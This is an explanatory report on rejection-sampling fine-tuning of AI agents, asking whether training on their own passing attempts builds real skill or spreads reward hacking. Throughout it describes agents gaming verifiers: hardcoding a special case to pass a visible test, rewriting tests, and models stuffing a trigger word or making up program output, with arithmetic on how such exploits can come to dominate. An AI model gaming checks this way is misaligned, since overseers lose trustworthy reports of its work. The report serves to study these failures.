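# Does training AI agents on their own successful attempts mainly improve real skill?

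## What training on successful attempts is, and what the claim says

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It runs a command or presses a button, reads what comes back, and continues until it submits a result. Developers often improve such agents by training them on their own successful attempts. They let the model attempt many tasks, check each result automatically, discard the failures, and train the model to imitate the remaining attempts. The method is cheap because nobody has to write example solutions, and developers now use it for agents that repair software, operate phones, and control desktop computers.

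The check for success is imperfect, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task at all. Researchers therefore disagree about what the model learns. Some think such training mostly strengthens honest problem-solving and seldom teaches the model to exploit the check. Others think it rewards any attempt that passes, including exploits.

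### The procedure, followed through one bug

Suppose a web library has a function that calculates how many pages a list of search results will fill, but it rounds down. With 21 results at 10 to a page, it returns 2, and the last result never appears. A user reports the bug. To turn this into a training task, developers package the code from before the fix with the user's report, a command line and a *verifier*, which is an automatic check that marks each attempt as passed or failed. The task with its tools, files and verifier is called the *environment*.

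For code, the verifier is usually a test suite. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) builds coding tasks from changes that GitHub projects had made to their own software. Its test suites combine fail-to-pass tests, which check the new behaviour (here, that 21 results give 3 pages), with pass-to-pass tests, which check that everything that worked before still works. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The project's own change serves as the *reference solution*, a known correct fix that researchers often call the gold patch.

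The model now attempts the task several times, say eight, through a *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. Random sampling makes the attempts differ. In one, the agent finds the function, reproduces the missing result, notices the rounding, changes it to round up, reruns the tests and submits. The full record of that attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the output it received, is a *trajectory*.

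The verifier then runs the tests on the code that each attempt left behind. Suppose three of the eight attempts pass. The *outcome filter* keeps those three and discards the other five, based only on the final result. Developers then fine-tune the model on the surviving trajectories, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to write what it wrote at each point, given what it had seen so far. They do this over thousands of tasks together. This process of sampling, filtering and imitating is called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, or RFT. Repeating the process with the newly trained model is called *expert iteration*.

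Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the quantity that training maximises as

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) ]

where x is the task, y the attempt, r the verifier's mark and p_θ the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the attempt. Since r is 0 or 1, failed attempts drop out of the sum and every passing attempt counts the same, however the agent got there. In the plain version, training also reinforces the detours and mistakes inside a passing attempt.

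Training a model on its own successful attempts can lower its performance. In *ROSS* (2026), the AllSpark Team took a language model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on its own earlier passing attempts. Its average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 75.19 to 75.99, but its average on two coding benchmarks fell from 42.09 to 40.84. When a second model first marked the sound passages and the team trained only on those, both averages rose, to 76.98 and 44.21. The differences are small, but the drop in coding suggests that a passing attempt is not always a good example.

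*GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method closely related to RFT. It scores each attempt against others at the same task. Training then makes attempts that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so the model learns from failures too. Many developers run RFT first and then GRPO.

### Where the method came from

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the expert, explored many continuations before choosing a move. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learned to imitate those choices, and the search then used the network to focus on more promising moves. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion. The apprentice copied moves that the search had improved, rather than whole games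 selected because they were won, as it would have with today's sort of pass-or-fail filter.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning before answering, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, the full method reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. They explicitly based the filter on the assumption that reasoning that leads to correct answers is of better quality than reasoning that leads to incorrect ones.

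The full method also used questions the model got wrong. Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint, then collected the reasoning it produced. They removed the hint from the training example so the model learned to produce such reasoning without seeing the answer.

The name RFT comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and kept the correct ones that used different equations. One round of training raised LLaMA-7B's score from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, which they attributed to a lack of variety, since fewer than three of its roughly 89 correct solutions per question were distinct.

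Singh and colleagues then ran several rounds of training on Google's larger PaLM 2 models, using mathematics and programming problems. They started each round's fine-tuning from the base model to limit drift. Improvement diminished after a couple of rounds. They didn't use STaR's hints, which in preliminary experiments had sharply increased the number of solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

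### Self-training and distillation

Yuan and colleagues got a higher figure for LLaMA-7B, 49.3%, when they pooled correct solutions from several models. Some of that improvement no longer comes from self-training. *Distillation* means training on attempts that another, usually stronger, model produced, and much published agent data consists of such attempts. According to *CodeScout* (2026), many methods for coding agents sample attempts from a stronger, often closed model, then train a smaller one on the successes.

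The filter may contribute little in such cases. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on coding attempts from SWE-smith, a public dataset in which 61% of attempts had failed. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Before this training, the model resolved 7.0% of the issues, a figure taken from earlier work with the same model and scaffold. Training on 5,000 passing attempts raised this to 30.9%, while training on 5,000 failed attempts alone raised it to about 28%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from imitating a competent agent, whether or not it succeeded.

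*Marathoner* uses both kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues had a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt their coding tasks using three scaffolds, kept only the attempts that scored 1, and fine-tuned a base model on them. They then trained that model on its own attempts with GRPO.

The loop in Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Voyager*, is closer to pure self-training. Their 4-billion-parameter agent operates an Android phone, and the verifier applies fixed rules to the state of the apps afterwards. Models of several sizes from the same Qwen3-VL family supplied the attempts for the first round. In later rounds the model just trained supplied them, on fresh tasks that a generator made by varying times, quantities and files. Over three rounds its pass@1 rose from 37% to 73%. (*Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is plain single-try success.)

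The distinction between self-training and distillation matters because the claim concerns a model's own attempts. A student model trained on a teacher's attempts can acquire skills it never had, and it can also pick up the teacher's bad habits. In self-training, the model imitates only things it already does some of the time, and training mainly changes how often it does them. Errors in a teacher's accepted attempts are therefore good evidence about verifiers, but much weaker evidence about whether self-training makes a model's own exploits more frequent.

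### Four kinds of passing attempt

In an *honest solution* to the page-count bug, the agent finds the rounding error and corrects it. The resulting code is right, and the trajectory shows a sensible way to fix the bug.

In a *lucky success* the code is also right, but the agent reached it by a poor method. It never works out what is wrong, swaps one rounding function for another, and stops when the tests pass. Chance plays a larger part when there are few possible answers. Zelikman and colleagues note that guessing answers about 20% of five-choice questions correctly, whatever the reasoning. When they sampled with more randomness to collect more correct answers, they also collected more bad reasoning. Models trained on these samples performed worse, and in arithmetic their written working became meaningless.

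*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes". The label is broader than pure chance, since it also covers blind retries, missing verification and work done in a muddled order. The percentage depends on where the paper sets the cutoff on a composite quality score.

An *honest but wrong solution* might still round down and then add 1. With 21 results this gives 3 pages, and the test passes. With 20 results it also gives 3, and users see an empty last page. The agent was trying to repair the function, but the verifier did not detect its mistake because no test covered an exact multiple of ten.

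A *deliberate exploit*, also called a reward hack, targets the verifier. The agent reads the test file, sees that it checks only one case, and adds a line that returns 3 whenever the number of results is 21. In other environments, an exploit might rewrite the test or use a leaked answer.

The added 1 and the special case for 21 are both *false positives*, wrong solutions that the verifier passes. A task is *hackable* if its verifier accepts a wrong solution that an attacker can find. The agent would probably learn different things from the two solutions, because adding 1 is a mistake about pages, while writing code to fit a visible test is a method that works on any task where the agent can read the tests and they check few cases. A reader can't always tell from the final code which of them happened, and may have to guess what the agent was trying to do even with the reasoning in the trajectory.

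Some developers look for false positives before they train. In *EvoCUA*, a paper on an agent that operates a desktop computer, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of their automatic checks with those of a separate scoring model, then inspected by hand a sample of the tasks where the two clearly disagreed. This catches faulty checks but would not catch a lucky success, because both verdicts would be correct.

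The outcome filter treats all four kinds alike, so what the model practises depends on their proportions. The scaffold can shift those proportions. For example, a prompt that demands passing tests by any means, a tight step limit and permission to edit the test files may lead the model to bend rules in ways it otherwise rarely would. If those attempts pass, fine-tuning makes rule-bending more likely, perhaps also under an ordinary prompt.

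In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues used hints to get reasoning from a model, then trained it to produce that reasoning without the hints. This shows how a behaviour can outlast the prompt that produced it. They did this deliberately and with correct answers, so their experiment shows only that the training step allows rule-bending to spread in the same way, and is not evidence that it does.

### The claim and the opposing view

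The claim is that training agents on their own successful attempts mainly builds *genuine competence*, meaning success that carries over to a new task and passes an independent, stricter check. It rests on four premises.

1. Accepted attempts are mostly honest. Of the trajectories that get through the outcome filter, most solve the task as its author meant.
2. The gains hold on new tasks and new checks. The trained model does better on *held-out tasks*, which it never met in training, and under verifiers other than the one that selected its training data.
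3. The wrong remainder does not grow into a habit. False positives stay a small and scattered part of the model's behaviour as the rounds go by.
4. Environments with frequent hacking are unusual. Where researchers report a lot of it, the verifier was exceptionally weak or they had set out to provoke it.

The premises can fail separately. Nearly all accepted attempts could be honest in the first round, and the few exploits could still become more common in later rounds. A model could also gain real skill and a tendency to write special cases in the same training run, in which case the claim would depend on whether the gain in skill was the main effect. The fourth premise determines how far good results from carefully built environments apply elsewhere.

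Those who take the opposing view argue that the same procedure can train models on exploits. The filter keeps attempts that pass, so it will keep exploits where they are easier to find than repairs. Each new round samples from a model that has already imitated some of them. If the benchmark relies on tests with the same gaps, the result will look like progress. They also argue that weak verifiers are not rare, since Zhang and colleagues drew on 100,000 code changes for their tasks and nobody reads every test at that scale.

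## How a success filter changes the mix of honest and exploiting attempts

On any one task, the outcome filter doesn't change the ratio of exploits to honest solutions. Across many tasks, however, the filtered training data can contain far more exploits than you would expect from the model's ordinary behaviour, because honest solutions are rare on hard tasks.

### One task

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in a share g of its attempts, passes by an exploit in a share e, and fails otherwise. The filter discards the failures, so the exploit share of accepted attempts is

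e / (g + e)

If g = 0.20 and e = 0.01 for the page-count bug, the model repairs the function 200 times and exploits the test 10 times in 1,000 attempts. The filter keeps all 210, so exploits rise from 1% of all attempts to 4.8% of accepted ones. The share of honest repairs rises by the same factor, so there are still 20 for every exploit.

Fine-tuning doesn't change this ratio either, provided the model learns each task separately. Singh and colleagues maximise a quantity that is highest when the model produces accepted attempts in the same proportions as the data. A model that fitted the data perfectly would repair the function in 95.2% of attempts and exploit the test in 4.8%. Every attempt would pass, so the next round's filter would remove nothing and the proportions would stay the same. If the model fits the data less closely, some failures remain, but both rates still rise by the same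 factor.

The exploit rate per attempt can still rise sharply. With g = 0.005 and e = 0.02, there are four exploits for every repair from the start. As training replaces failures with passing attempts, the exploit rate can rise from 2% to 80% while the ratio of exploits to repairs stays the same.

GRPO may not preserve the ratio of repairs to exploits. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO as a competition among a few recurring approaches to a task. In their equations, the most common of several correct approaches grows until it has displaced the others. The derivation covers only correct approaches, but the algebra uses only the rewards, so the result should also hold for an exploit that always passes. If so, the exploit would die out where repairs outnumber exploits 20 to 1, but would displace the repair where exploits outnumber repairs 4 to 1. If the honest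 attempts are split among several different repairs, though, a single exploit could displace them all even if it starts out rarer than the repairs combined.

### Several tasks together

Now put three tasks into one training set, with the same number of attempts at each.

| Task | Honest rate g | Exploit rate e | Exploit share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4.8% |
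| Hard | 0.005 | 0.02 | 80% |

Exploits make up 1.3% of all attempts and 4.7% of accepted ones. The share among accepted attempts is low because 72% of them come from the easy task and only 3% from the hard task.

To keep easy tasks from dominating the data, a developer may keep just one accepted attempt per task, chosen at random. With the same model and verifier as before, the hard task then supplies a third of the training set, and the expected exploit share is the average of the three percentages in the last column, or 28.8%. Yuan and colleagues' rule of keeping only solutions with different equations probably works a little like this limit, since easy tasks produce the most repeats.

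The 28.8% figure assumes that at least one attempt at the hard task always passes. With eight attempts, that happens only 18% of the time, and the exploit share over many such sets of tasks is about 10%. With 100 attempts, it happens 92% of the time, and the share is about 27%. Sampling more attempts therefore raises the exploit share under a quota, but doesn't change the expected proportions without one.

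GRPO gives a passing attempt more weight when fewer attempts in its group pass, because it divides each attempt's distance from the group's average mark by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight passes, it scores about 2.65. If five in eight pass, each scores about 0.77. The lone pass therefore gets more than three times the weight, and on a hard task it may well be an exploit. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. They also describe a variant that drops groups in which every attempt got the same mark. This discards the tasks that the model always passes, which are likely to have the cleanest data.

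Developers can reduce the share of exploits by dropping tasks that the model almost never passes. Without the hard task, the exploit share in the example falls to 2.4%, or 3.2% with one attempt per task. However, the model then no longer trains on the tasks it could learn the most from. Dropping tasks this way also works best early on, because exploits count toward the pass rate. Once the model exploits the hard task 80% of the time, the task looks easy and is no longer dropped.

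### Honest mistakes and competence

A similar formula covers wrong solutions that the model did not aim at the verifier. Let c be the model's competence on a task, meaning the share of its attempts that are correct, and f the share of wrong attempts that the verifier passes. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the wrong share of accepted attempts is

(1 − c)f / ((1 − c)f + c)

With f = 0.05, wrong attempts make up 4.8% of those that pass when c = 0.5 and 48.7% when c = 0.05. The verifier is equally strict in both cases, but at the lower competence the model produces 19 wrong attempts for every correct one, so many more wrong attempts pass for each correct one.

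This supports the claim in one respect. As the model gets better at a given set of tasks, a smaller share of its accepted attempts is wrong, even if nobody improves the tests. Going from 5% to 50% competence cuts that share by nine tenths.

But developers rarely keep training on the same tasks. A model learns little from tasks it always solves, and in Rad and colleagues' equations it learns fastest when about half its attempts succeed. If a developer kept replacing tasks to hold competence near 50%, 4.8% of the data would be wrong in every round, however skilled the model became. Moving on to tasks at 5% competence would bring the share back to 48.7%. The share of wrong data depends on how hard the tasks are for the current model, so a stronger model does not automatically mean cleaner data.

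The false-positive rate f can also change. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At 50% competence, this would raise the wrong share from 24% to 45%, and competence would have to reach 72% to bring it back to 24%. With a fixed test suite, f may change less. Rad and colleagues expect tests to cover less as programming problems get harder, but they did not measure this.

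Verifiers also reject correct work. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) shows that if a grader rejects correct attempts at a constant rate q and never passes wrong ones, the expected update in a simple form of group-based training shrinks by a factor of 1 − q but keeps its direction. This only slows training. But when some wrong attempts also pass, each rejected correct attempt raises the share of wrong attempts among those that pass. The verifier without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. At c = 0.05 and f = 0.05, rejecting 49% of correct attempts would raise the wrong share from 48.7% to 65%.

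Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how the share of passing solutions that are wrong varies with a model's competence. They collected at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, from models of very different strength. They then ran the solutions that passed the standard tests against much larger test suites. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that failed these suites, and the relation was close to linear. The researchers speculate that this is because weaker models understand the problems less well. The formula would produce the same pattern even if every wrong program were equally likely to pass the standard tests, because weaker models write more wrong programs.

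Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so using a single f for a whole benchmark is a simplification. Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the false positives and found logical errors, missed edge cases and code too slow for large inputs, all of which look like honest mistakes.

A statistical model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval divides the tasks into two kinds: 58% are easy, with a competence of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a competence of 0.13. The tests pass a quarter of all wrong solutions. These figures imply that 3.6% of accepted solutions to the easy tasks are wrong, compared with 62.6% for the hard ones. If Llama makes one attempt at every task, 16.5% of the solutions that pass are wrong. If it retries each task until a solution passes, the figure rises to 28.4%, because every hard task then contributes a solution. A single rejection raises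 the probability that a task is hard from 42% to 83%.

Retrying until an attempt passes is the same as keeping one accepted attempt per task. Stroebl and colleagues studied retrying with models that were already trained, and showed that it has a maximum accuracy that more computing cannot raise. If a weak model's passing solutions are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy by retrying. They suggest that training data selected this way has the same weakness, but they did not train a model to test this.

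### When repeated rounds clean the data

Later rounds of training may remove the wrong attempts that the verifier accepted earlier, depending on whether it makes the same mistake again.

Suppose the model's mistakes are random, so that each wrong attempt has a fresh 5% chance of passing. At 5% competence, there are 19 wrong attempts for every correct one before filtering and 0.95 after. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, the next round's filter again passes only 5% of the wrong attempts, leaving about 0.05 for every correct one. Wrong attempts make up 48.7% of the filtered data after the first round, 4.5% after the second and 0.2% after the third. In general, each round multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct attempts by the verifier's pass rate for wrong work divided by its pass rate for correct work. The data therefore gets cleaner whenever correct work passes more often than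 wrong work.

Rad and colleagues derived the same threshold for GRPO. They express it with the Youden index,

J = TPR − FPR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct attempts that pass, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong attempts that pass. A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. In their equations, wrong approaches shrink towards zero when J is positive, grow until they dominate when it is negative, and show no trend at zero. As long as J is positive, errors slow learning down without changing where it ends. They call this "rate, not fate".

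They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and corrupting the marks at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with clean marks, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. At J = 0.3 it reached 16.0% when every error rejected correct work and 14.6% when every error accepted wrong work, so accepting wrong work seems to do somewhat more damage. The prediction about the endpoint remains open because the runs stopped while the models trained on noisy marks were still behind.

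In some of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, training also tolerated a high rate of random errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the marks flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean marks. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

Errors in real test suites are systematic rather than random. A program with a special case for 21 results passes the 21-result test every time, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes the false positives of deployed suites as persistent in this way. If the 5% of wrong attempts that pass are always the same programs, they pass again in every round, so the ratio stays at 0.95 and the wrong share at 48.7%.

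A verifier that passes all correct work and 5% of wrong work has an excellent J of 0.95, but it can still pass a particular exploit every time. Rad and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case because they assume that all wrong approaches pass at the same rate. For an exploit that always passes, the relevant difference is TPR − 1, which is at most zero. If the verifier also rejects a random tenth of correct work, the difference is −0.1, and the ratio of exploits to honest solutions would grow by a ninth each round, nearly tripling in ten rounds.

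In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors directly. They trained small models on arithmetic problems with a method closely related to GRPO, using a verifier that was correct except for one planted fault. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format, and the fault only delayed their progress. When it accepted wrong answers close to the right one, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50, and progress stalled because the verifier's marks no longer distinguished good attempts from bad.

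The worst results came from a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular word. In Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The model put "Certainly" before mostly sound arithmetic, but when the word was "python" it wrote code that nobody ran and made up the output. When the fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Few real verifiers have a fault that one word can trigger on every problem, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about ordinary test suites. But the results show that J, or any average error rate measured before training, can fail to reflect the error that decides the outcome.

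### When tasks are not learned separately

Fine-tuning changes one set of weights that the model uses for all tasks, so a method like fitting code to visible tests can carry over to tasks where the model has never used it. The argument from fixed ratios is based on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

A success filter raises the share of whichever approach passes more often when the model tries it. Suppose that on fresh tasks the model tries an honest repair in 99% of attempts and an exploit in 1%, and that honest repairs pass 10% of the time and exploits 90%. Exploits then make up 8.3% of the accepted attempts. If each round of training leaves the model using the two approaches in the proportions just accepted, with unchanged success rates, exploits make up 45% of accepted attempts in the second round and 88% in the third. The ratio of exploits to honest repairs grows ninefold with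 each round of filtering because exploits pass nine times as often.

This example is pessimistic because it assumes that the approach carries over completely and the skill not at all. If honest repairs came to succeed half the time, the ratio of exploits to honest repairs would grow by a factor of only 1.8 per round. If they succeeded more than 90% of the time, exploits would become rarer. So even when approaches carry over freely, honest repairs can come to outnumber exploits if the model improves quickly enough or the developer makes the exploit harder to pull off.

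Carry-over between questions can also help honest attempts. In the run with 40% of questions flipped, training rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones on those questions. A model that learned each question separately would have got worse at them. Qwen2.5-7B improved anyway, probably because sound reasoning helps on many questions, while the wrong answers had little in common. A model is therefore less likely to learn scattered mistakes than one trick that works everywhere.

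### Small samples and unequal lengths

The formulas give averages, and the results of eight attempts at a task can differ widely from them. On the hard task with g = 0.005 and e = 0.02, eight attempts usually produce no pass. When they produce exactly one, it is an exploit four times in five. A model trained heavily on that single attempt may stop producing the honest repair, and then later rounds can't select it. The average over many such tasks still matches the formula, but the passing attempts on each task drift towards all exploits or all repairs. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population. In their model the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving them takes four times as many attempts.

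The model learns from every piece of text in a trajectory, so in a short fine-tuning run, longer attempts have more influence unless the developer corrects for length. In the three-task example, exploits are 4.7% of the accepted attempts, but they supply only 1.6% of the training text if honest repairs are three times as long. They supply 13% if the exploits are three times as long, perhaps because the agent first searches the system for the test files. A tight step limit also works against honest repairs, because it cuts off the longest ones before they can pass.

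## Gains on held-out tasks and what they show

Developers who train agents on successful attempts usually report higher scores on tasks outside the training data. These gains are the main evidence for the claim's second premise, that what the model learns holds on new tasks and under new checks. But tidier output, or a trick that happens to work on the new tasks, can also raise scores. How to interpret the gains also depends on whether the model imitated its own successes or a stronger model's.

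### Three grades of held-out test

The simplest way to check what an agent learned from training on bugs like the page-count error is to try it on other bugs from the same collection. If its score rises, the agent hasn't merely memorised particular fixes. But this check grades fixes with the same sort of tests as training did, so a habit of writing special cases for visible tests would also raise the score.

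A different benchmark is a harder test because other people chose the software and wrote the checks. *SWE-Next* (2026), for example, trains agents on tasks from code repositories that don't overlap with those in SWE-bench, then tests them on SWE-bench, so familiarity with the training repositories can't explain a gain. However, most coding benchmarks rely on unit tests, so a trick that passes weak tests in one benchmark may also pass them in another.

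Stricter tests can show whether the gain comes from wrong solutions that passed the original tests. For the page-count bug, tests that also tried 20 and 31 results would reject both the fix that adds 1 and the fix that treats 21 as a special case. If the trained agent still beats the untrained one on stricter tests like these, more of its solutions are probably right.

| Test | What it rules out | What could still explain a gain |
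|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same source | Memorised fixes | Tricks that suit this source's verifier, better formatting |
| A different benchmark | Peculiarities of the training source | Weaknesses that both verifiers share, better formatting, leaked answers |
| A stricter check on the solutions | False positives that the usual check misses | Better formatting, leaked answers |

Most of the agent studies below tested on a benchmark separate from the training tasks. None of the teams rechecked their agents' solutions with stricter tests, so their results can't show how much of a gain comes from wrong solutions that pass the original tests.

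### Gains from a stronger model's successes

SWE-agent-LM-32B is an open coding agent whose developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 accepted attempts. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced those attempts. The training tasks came from a collection called SWE-smith. The developers reported that the agent resolves 40.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection. Because the agent learned from another model's attempts, this result is evidence about distillation and only weak evidence about self-training.

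The score also depends heavily on the setup. The agent resolved 36.4% of tasks when Lauffer and colleagues evaluated it themselves. Slinko and colleagues trained a model of the same family and size on about as many passing attempts from SWE-smith, and it averaged 30.9% over seven runs. They also found that two runs of the same trained model can differ by up to 4.8 points, so a gain of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

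Their comparison of filters does use repeated runs. Training on 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed attempts gave a score of 28.5%. Dropping the failed attempts added 2.4 points to that score, while keeping them but masking the steps that a second model judged harmful added 3.7. The agent still reads masked steps during training but doesn't learn to write them. With either method, the agent resolved 45.8% of issues at least once in seven runs, so masking seems to have made it more consistent without extending the range of issues it could resolve.

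The second model flagged only 28% of the steps that people had labelled harmful. When Slinko and colleagues masked steps in the passing attempts as well, the score was only 29.4%.

Another weakness of copying whole attempts is that the student never sees how the teacher would recover from the student's mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues therefore let a 32-billion-parameter student start each attempt and had Claude take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. They trained the student only on Claude's part of the attempts that passed, plus some attempts that Claude had made alone. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.2% to 40.0%.

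Some of that rise may come from submitting a patch more often. The share of attempts that ended without a submitted patch fell by about 4 points. Even if all those extra submissions had passed, the remaining 5 points or so must come from submitted patches passing more often.

### Gains from the model's own successes

Lauffer and colleagues also tested self-training directly. They let the student models work alone, kept the attempts that passed every test, removed those with obvious loops, and fine-tuned the students on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter student improved little, if at all, and the 32-billion-parameter student got much worse.

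A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The team also tried training the larger student on the part it had written itself in the attempts that Claude had taken over. The student then scored 31.8%, losing nearly all of the gain from Claude's part, even though all of these attempts had passed. Training the smaller student the same way made no difference.

At least some of this damage comes from poor work habits, and the team doesn't trace it to exploits. Some tasks were so easy that an agent could get stuck in a loop and still pass the tests. The team used a simple filter to remove attempts with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger student's training attempts met either condition, but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. For the smaller student, the share was 8.5%, and leaving them in lowered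 its score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before this training.

These looping attempts are lucky successes, as defined earlier. They did damage out of proportion to their number, probably because each repeats the same action many times and the model learns from every repetition.

Xue and colleagues saw something similar in their desktop agent, which began clicking the same spot repeatedly when they left redundant steps in its successful attempts. Self-training worked once they used another model to mask those steps. Over three rounds of RFT, a 72-billion-parameter agent scored 2.61, 6.79 and then 8.12 points above its starting score on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The training data also grew from 20,000 samples to a million over those rounds, so the separate effects of repetition and more data are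 unclear.

This is good evidence that self-training can help on a benchmark that other people wrote. Xue and colleagues had also removed training tasks that matched OSWorld in their instructions, starting settings or success conditions. But the gain is much smaller than the headline result for their 32-billion-parameter model, which rose from 41.0% to 56.7%. RFT contributed 3.1 points of that increase. The largest contribution, 4.8 points, came from redefining the actions available to the agent, such as letting it hold down a key while clicking. Without such actions, some spreadsheet tasks were practically impossible.

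The same 32-billion-parameter model's score on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to the general-purpose data they mixed in, which lacked the long reasoning that the original model was trained on. The 72-billion-parameter version lost only about 1.5 points.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports an unusually large effect of filtering the attempts used for training. The team had GLM-4.6, an open model, attempt coding tasks built from real changes to GitHub projects, then fine-tuned it on those attempts. Its average score over five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered attempts, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones.

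But the team filtered attempts with a model, GLM-4.6, rather than a test suite. GLM-4.6 compared each patch with the project's own change and scored how well the two matched in function, from 0 to 1. The team discarded attempts that still scored below 0.8 after up to three rounds of feedback. A patch that merely got past a few tests would often have failed this comparison, so the result is weak evidence about filters that only run tests.

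The benefits of the filtered training are also narrow. The entire rise in the average came from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems, where the score rose from 6.2% to 16.9%. The published scores are consistent with a set of 65 problems, which would mean the model solved seven more after training. The other four benchmarks averaged 49.1% before training and 48.5% after. SWE-bench grades solutions by running tests, so a gain there would have held up under a truly different verifier, but the score rose only one point, from 60.8% to 61.8%.

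Training on unfiltered attempts, by contrast, lowered the SWE-bench score to 9.0%. In principle, a model that imitates all of its own attempts should score about the same as before, since it already produces them in those proportions. Such a large drop suggests that something else went wrong, possibly because the team collected the attempts with two scaffolds and tested with a third. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of filtering.

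In the team's main result, GLM-4.6 rose from 15.7% to 23.1% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use well beyond coding, after training on 239 very long attempts, each at a chain of up to five related changes. In the filter comparison, however, its Toolathlon score fell slightly, to 14.4%, so the choice of tasks seems to matter as much as the filter.

### Why SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence than it was

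Many of these scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One was contamination, meaning that models had seen the benchmark's problems and solutions in their training data. The other was faulty tests. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

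The faulty tests make honest agents look worse than they are. If the tests rejected every correct solution to those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so further gains near that limit could partly reflect knowledge of what the tests require. This matters less for agents that score between 30% and 40%.

Contamination affects a model's score more than the change in its score, because the base model's training data already included the same material. A rise from 31.2% to 40.0% is therefore still informative, but it isn't conclusive, since fine-tuning might also make a memorised fix easier to recall. A cleaner test would use issues that arose after the models' training data ended, but neither Lauffer and colleagues nor Slinko and colleagues ran one.

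### GRPO and RFT on the same problems

A smaller experiment in *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) avoids most of these difficulties. It compared RFT with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles that a program generates and solves exactly. One hard puzzle takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median. The verifier accepts only the correct answer, 652. The model has no test file to read and no weak test suite to satisfy, so the experiment shows what training on successes does when exploits are practically impossible.

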